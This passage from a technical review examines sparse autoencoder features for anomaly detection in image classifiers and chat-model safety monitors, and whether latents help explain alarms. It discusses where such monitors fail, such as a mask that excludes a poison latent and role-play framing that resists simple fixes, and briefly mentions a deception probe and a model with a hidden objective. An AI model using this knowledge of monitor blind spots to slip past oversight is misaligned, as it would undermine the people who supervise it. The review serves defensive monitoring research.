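Shin and Kim tested a detector that uses an SAE only to choose directions, and they ran the kind of control that the two SAE detectors lack. The SAE's encoder doesn't run when the detector scores a new image. For each class, they take the 16 latents with the highest average activation, whose decoder directions define a 16-dimensional subspace. The detector projects the raw activation onto the subspace for the predicted class and computes a squared Mahalanobis distance there, using that class's covariance matrix. It then standardises this score and an existing anomaly score, and adds half of the first to the second.

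In Shin and Kim's tests, adding this score raised the near AUROC of all 18 existing detectors on all seven models. The table shows the results of adding it to the rescaled Mahalanobis distance, with the 16 directions taken from other sources.

| Added score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.799 | 0.747 | 0.789 |
| Random directions | 0.796 | 0.745 | 0.785 |
| Random SAE latents | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.780 |
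| Most active SAE latents of the class | 0.812 | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Principal components of the class | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.814 |

Random directions don't help, so the gain depends on finding directions that matter for the class. Both an SAE and principal component analysis (PCA) can find them. PCA does slightly better on the two transformers and worse on ResNet-50. Over all seven models, the SAE was the safer choice because it was never more than 0.009 behind the best alternative, while PCA was up to 0.019 behind. Shin and Kim suspect that PCA does worse because it finds each class's directions from that class's images alone, while an SAE learns its dictionary from all the classes together.

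The class-specific covariance matters too. With one covariance matrix for all classes, the SAE directions gave almost no gain on ResNet-50.

Shin and Kim also explain that they don't score the latents directly because two images of the same class share only about 5 of the 32 latents active on each image in their SAE for ViT-B/16. Individual images can therefore match their class's average profile poorly, even when that profile is stable, as Oh and colleagues found.

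### From image classes to open-ended text

The most useful lesson for language models is probably that a simple baseline, dividing activations by their length, removed most of the SAE detectors' apparent advantage. This step takes one line of code and is worth trying on language models, where massive activations can make some vectors extremely long. Subtracting the distance to a Gaussian fitted to all normal data may also transfer. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* reports that this helped to recognise text requests outside a fixed list of intents.

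Both SAE detectors for images use the classifier's prediction to choose one of 1,000 class profiles. People defined those classes and labelled the training images. A chat model has no such list of classes, so Chen and colleagues had to use clusters instead, and they could choose the number of clusters well only with the help of unsafe examples. Their FREQMASK-KM detector also adds up differences without adjusting for how much each latent varies within a cluster. This could be one reason why separate masks for each cluster didn't help, given how much the class's own covariance mattered for images.

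An image classifier also condenses each image into one vector, which training has made suitable for separating the classes. Researchers comparing detectors on images therefore don't have to choose which tokens each detector should use, a choice that complicated several of the comparisons on text. The raw-activation baselines also rank differently on images and text. Gaussian mixture models were among the best detectors on chat models, but Müller and Hein note that nobody had made them work at ImageNet's scale without changing how the classifier is trained.

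Image benchmarks and chat monitors differ most in what a detector should flag. On the image benchmark, it should flag anything outside the training classes. Karmacharya and colleagues also ran tests in which it should flag familiar objects in corrupted or stylised pictures, and their SAE detector had the best average on these tests for both models. The equivalent in a chat monitor would be flagging an ordinary question in an unfamiliar language or format. A detector can therefore do very well on image benchmarks because it is sensitive to benign novelty, the same sensitivity that caused many false alarms for Chen and colleagues and for Feng and colleagues.

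## What the sparse features add once an alarm is raised

If a detector flags harmless inputs just because they are unfamiliar, someone has to work out which alarms indicate danger. Sparse features might help with this even where they don't improve detection. But the explanations they provide have to be tested separately, because a latent can separate two classes well and still have a misleading description. They also have to be compared with baselines, the simplest of which is reading the conversation that set off the alarm.

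### From a score to a list of latents

An analyst first calculates how much each latent contributed to the score. In a *k*-sparse probe, latent *j* contributes *v*ⱼ*z*ⱼ. In FREQMASK-KM, it contributes its distance from the cluster centre, |*z*ⱼ − μⱼ|. The analyst then reads the descriptions of the largest contributors and the texts that activate them most. Finally, the analyst changes one of these activations and recomputes the score to see whether the alarm would still go off.

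The detector doesn't have to use latents itself. In a hybrid design, a detector on raw activations raises the alarm and an SAE breaks down the score afterwards. For a dense linear probe, the breakdown is exact:

**w** · **a** + *b* = Σⱼ (**w** · **d**ⱼ) *z*ⱼ + **w** · (**a** − **â**) + constant

Suppose a probe raises an alarm when a prompt scores above 2.5, and a prompt scores 4.0. The probe's constant term is zero. A latent for role-play scripts contributes 2.1 to the score, one for weapons 1.2, all the other latents together 0.1, and the reconstruction residual 0.6. Without the role-play latent, the score would be 1.9 and there would be no alarm. The residual has no description, so anyone explaining the alarm has to report its 0.6 as unexplained.

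Removing a latent lowers a linear probe's score by exactly that latent's contribution, so the analyst learns nothing new by removing it and rescoring. The analyst does need to rescore with the Mahalanobis distance, because it depends on how the coordinates vary together and isn't a sum of separate contributions. In both cases, removing the latent tests only the detector. To find out whether a latent affects what the model writes, the analyst has to change it inside the model and run the remaining layers.

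An accurate explanation of the score can still miss the danger. In the earlier example of FREQMASK-KM with four latents, the mask excluded the poison latent, and three quarters of the score came from the answer's low politeness. An analyst who listed the contributions would correctly attribute most of the score to rudeness, but would find the poison latent only by also checking the latents that the mask excluded.

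### Flaws in the training data

Latents have been most clearly useful for explaining datasets. Smith and colleagues found their question-mark latent by looking for latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. From it, they saw that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The classes also had other accidental differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

The team presumes that the dense probe would have learned these differences and generalised less well if the data had not been cleaned. But it gives no scores from before the cleaning, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Because the latents were useful here for what they revealed about the data, the SAE didn't have to belong to the model that would later be monitored. The team suggests using Gemma 2 and its SAEs to check a dataset before training a probe on a larger model.

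Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in two datasets, including label errors in CoLA. They found the CoLA errors through a latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar and had an AUROC of 0.76. When it was active on a sentence labelled grammatical, the label was often wrong. The team later found that logistic regression on raw activations exposed the same kind of error, though less reliably.

The second dataset was meant to test whether a probe can tell human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent with an AUROC of 0.82 was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts ended in a full stop more often, and the human texts ended in a space more often. The team then ran an ordinary dense probe over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and found that it too was most active on punctuation. Anyone can interpret a dense probe this way, by looking at the texts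 it scores highest.

This weakens the case for SAEs, since both flaws were visible without one. But the team found both with latents first, so it already knew the answer when it tried the ordinary probe. A fairer test would give each method to people who don't know what is wrong with the data. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that a probe has only one direction, so the texts that score highest on it reveal the most prominent cue, while separate latents can reveal several. Public websites also describe many latents, which saves work.

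Smith and colleagues seem unsure whether they needed SAEs. They say they could plausibly have found the problems without them, given more time, but might never have noticed the missing questions if they had used only linear probes and not read through the data. Marks counts reading a probe's top texts as a form of interpretability, so he thinks the baseline's success shifts credit from SAEs mostly to another interpretability method.

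### Letting a person choose the latents

Once an engineer knows about a misleading cue, the obvious remedy is to fix the data, as Google DeepMind did. Marks is more interested in cases where no available data separates the cue from the thing the classifier should detect. For example, a model that says what it believes to be true gives the same answers as one that says what it thinks its evaluators believe, as long as the evaluators are right. He thinks about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering unforeseen problems, and most of it from cases like this one.

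His example of a solution is SHIFT, the method behind the biography experiment. A blog post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, explains the procedure and questions the test. The classifier in this experiment has to tell nurses from professors. SHIFT first ranks latents by their effect on the classifier, so an engineer needs to check only the top ones. After switching off the irrelevant latents, the engineer can also train the classifier further on the same biased data.

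The test used biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. The original, biased probe was 63% accurate, while one trained on balanced data was 93% accurate. Switching off 55 latents raised the biased probe's accuracy to 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93%.

Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training text did about as well. A probe trained on the edited biographies was 93.7% accurate at the model's first layer and 86.5% accurate at the layer used in the original experiment. The post also found that most of SHIFT's benefit came from latents that track individual words. Switching off only the 10 latents computed directly from the token embeddings, before the model has used any context, gave 85.6% accuracy.

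Marks still thinks the idea is sound. The only other technique he knows of that works under the same conditions is a concept bottleneck network, a classifier that has to reach its decision through named concepts. He isn't sure anyone needs interpretability to discover the gender cue, but he claims that once someone knows about the cue, interpretability can remove it without labelled examples of gender.

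A commenter on the token-deletion post worries that SHIFT may have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deletion fails. The commenter also notes that SHIFT has the advantage of being able to reveal a cue nobody had noticed, whereas an engineer has to know which words matter before deleting them.

Detecting harmful requests would be a harder test. Role-play framing, for instance, can't be removed by deleting a short list of words, so any advantage SHIFT has could show there. The existing evidence is thin. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on shifted data, having a language model choose the relevant latents helped little. The post proposes using SHIFT to improve a deception probe and says follow-up studies have had promising results, but in fairly artificial settings.

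### The hybrid design in visual inspection

*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (De Santis, Leo and Brambilla, 2026) tested the hybrid design on photographs of manufactured goods and other objects. Its detector, PatchCore, stores activations for small patches of normal images and scores a new image by how far its patches are from their nearest stored neighbours. A patch may differ from its neighbour because of a defect, but also because of a reflection or a new background.

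The team trained an SAE on these differences, with a separate dictionary of 64 latents for each category of object. Up to 4 latents could be active on a patch. For each latent, GPT-5.6 Sol received the patches where the latent was most active and similar patches where it was inactive. The model then described the latent and labelled it as an anomaly, a distractor or uncertain. Labelling a category cost about $3. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 22 latents per category as anomalies and 41 as distractors.

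The team then switched off the distractors, multiplied the anomaly latents by a factor between 1 and 5, and added back the part of the difference that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They rescored the result with PatchCore. In one example, switching off a latent described as an upside-down packet label lowered a defective image's score by 42%. In another, switching off a latent for glare lowered a normal image's score by 29%.

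The table gives AUROCs. The first two columns are averages over 40 categories, with and without artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. The last two are averages over three categories from RobustAD, a benchmark that also includes photographs taken with different lighting, positions and backgrounds.

| Method | 40 categories | 40 categories, corrupted | RobustAD | RobustAD, new conditions |
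|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.872 | 0.807 | 0.875 | 0.607 |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 0.787 | 0.769 | 0.852 | 0.648 |
| Edits to random latents | 0.854 | 0.789 | 0.891 | 0.606 |
| Edits guided by labelled images | 0.881 | 0.819 | 0.891 | 0.564 |
| Edits guided by descriptions | 0.886 | 0.821 | 0.906 | 0.660 |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same SAE and the same images. In the first of these rows, the team ignored the descriptions and classified each latent by whether it was more active on anomalous or normal images. This worked almost as well on the 40 categories, but it made the detector worse under RobustAD's new conditions, where the descriptions helped. With only a few dozen images, a background can look like a sign of a defect, and a model that recognises it as a background can avoid that mistake.

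The RobustAD result should be read with some caution, however. About four fifths of the gain under new conditions comes from circuit boards, where the AUROC rose from 0.39, which is worse than chance, to 0.52, which is roughly chance. For RobustAD, GPT-5.6 Sol also received a written description of what a normal object should look like, which the method without descriptions couldn't use. Under the original conditions, edits to random latents produced about half of the gain.

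These edits also require labelled examples. The SAE's training images included anomalies (typically about 10 per category in the main set), and the team used the labels to choose the multiplication factor. The result therefore doesn't show that descriptions can improve a detector that has only normal data. The gains also depended on the image network. With an older one, the average change across five categories was slightly negative.

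The most worrying result for explaining alarms is that the detector could do nearly as well without the described latents. When De Santis and colleagues scored only the part of each difference that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, the AUROC was 0.870, compared with 0.872 for PatchCore. The reconstructed part alone gave 0.837, so the latents do carry information about anomalies, but a list of them may explain only a small part of why an alarm went off.

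An engineer could try the same approach on a chat monitor. Feng and colleagues saw false alarms on Swahili conversations. If latents for Swahili account for much of the distance behind those alarms, the engineer could switch those latents off and rescore the conversations. The baseline would be hard to beat, though, because adding a few Swahili conversations to the normal data had already removed most of the false alarms.

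### How reliable the descriptions are

Some automatic descriptions of latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who saw that description next to an alarm would look for the wrong thing. *DECODE* (2026) notes that the language models used to describe latents are prone to writing unfaithful descriptions.

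The usual readability score depends on how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from its description. Researchers average this score over all latents, which can hide the problem. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE could score well on average by having thousands of readable latents for rare word pairs, while relying mostly on a few unreadable ones. They recommend giving more weight to latents that are active more often. In their own SAEs, these latents tended to be less readable. If this holds more widely, FREQMASK-KM's alarms would be harder to explain, because that detector uses only the most frequently active latents.

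How well a description explains an alarm also depends on how strongly the latent activates. Smith and colleagues observe that weak activations often don't seem interpretable, and descriptions rely heavily on the texts where a latent is strongest. An alarm may depend on a familiar latent being slightly weaker than usual, and the description is a poor guide to such a change.

An accurate description of when a latent is active may not reveal what it does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, gives the example of a sentiment latent, which might predict a text's sentiment, let researchers change the model's tone, or be part of how the model judges sentiment. Each claim needs a different test. The survey treats a description as a hypothesis, to be checked on new examples that should activate the latent and on similar ones that shouldn't.

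*From Input to Output* (2026) found that descriptions of when latents are active were most reliable at the earliest layer it tested, but the link between a latent's activation and its effect on the output was clearer at a late layer. An analyst mainly needs to know when latents are active to explain why a detector fired, but needs to know how they affect the output to predict what the model is about to do.

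Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the model's weights instead of example texts to calculate which words each latent makes more likely. They then check whether the top words are similar in spelling and meaning and whether a few of them dominate. On average, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models passed. The exact share means little because Liu and Deng chose the thresholds themselves. A latent that fails could still have an accurate description, since it might, for example, affect where the model directs its attention instead of promoting particular words.

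The choice of SAE adds further uncertainty. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites earlier findings that SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn very different features, and that SAEs trained on unsuitable data often capture quirks of the dataset. Two SAEs could therefore lead to different explanations of the same alarm, so an analyst could train a second SAE and rely mainly on what the two explanations share. Feature absorption also makes it unsafe to draw conclusions from a latent's absence from the list.

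An explanation can help detection even when its details are uncertain. On ten categories, De Santis and colleagues had two other models label the same latents. Pairs of models agreed on between 68% and 81% of the labels, but the edits improved the average AUROC whichever of the three models did the labeling. Better detection is therefore only weak evidence that a particular description is right.

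### Whether explanations help reviewers

These experiments measured detectors and descriptions, but did not test whether latents help reviewers judge alarms faster or more accurately. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 exchanges, LEARNEDMASK-LORA produced 4,995 false alarms and caught 62 harmful exchanges. If a list of latents saved reviewers 20 seconds on each false alarm, it would save them about 28 hours. But if misleading descriptions led them to dismiss a tenth of the real alarms, about six of those 62 harmful exchanges would get through.

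Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning reviewers to see the conversation alone, with a language model's summary, or with the latents behind the alarm. A fourth group could see the latents with shuffled descriptions, to check whether any explanation at all makes reviewers more confident. Researchers should report accuracy separately for real and false alarms, because when nearly all alarms are false, an explanation that led reviewers to dismiss every alarm would still produce high overall accuracy.

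The summary could be as useful as the sparse features. In his reply to Marks, Rajamanoharan said it was still unclear whether SAEs lead to better hypotheses about a model's behaviour than methods that need no access to its internals. Marks similarly found that ordinary semantic search was a good baseline in an exercise where teams investigated a model with a hidden objective.
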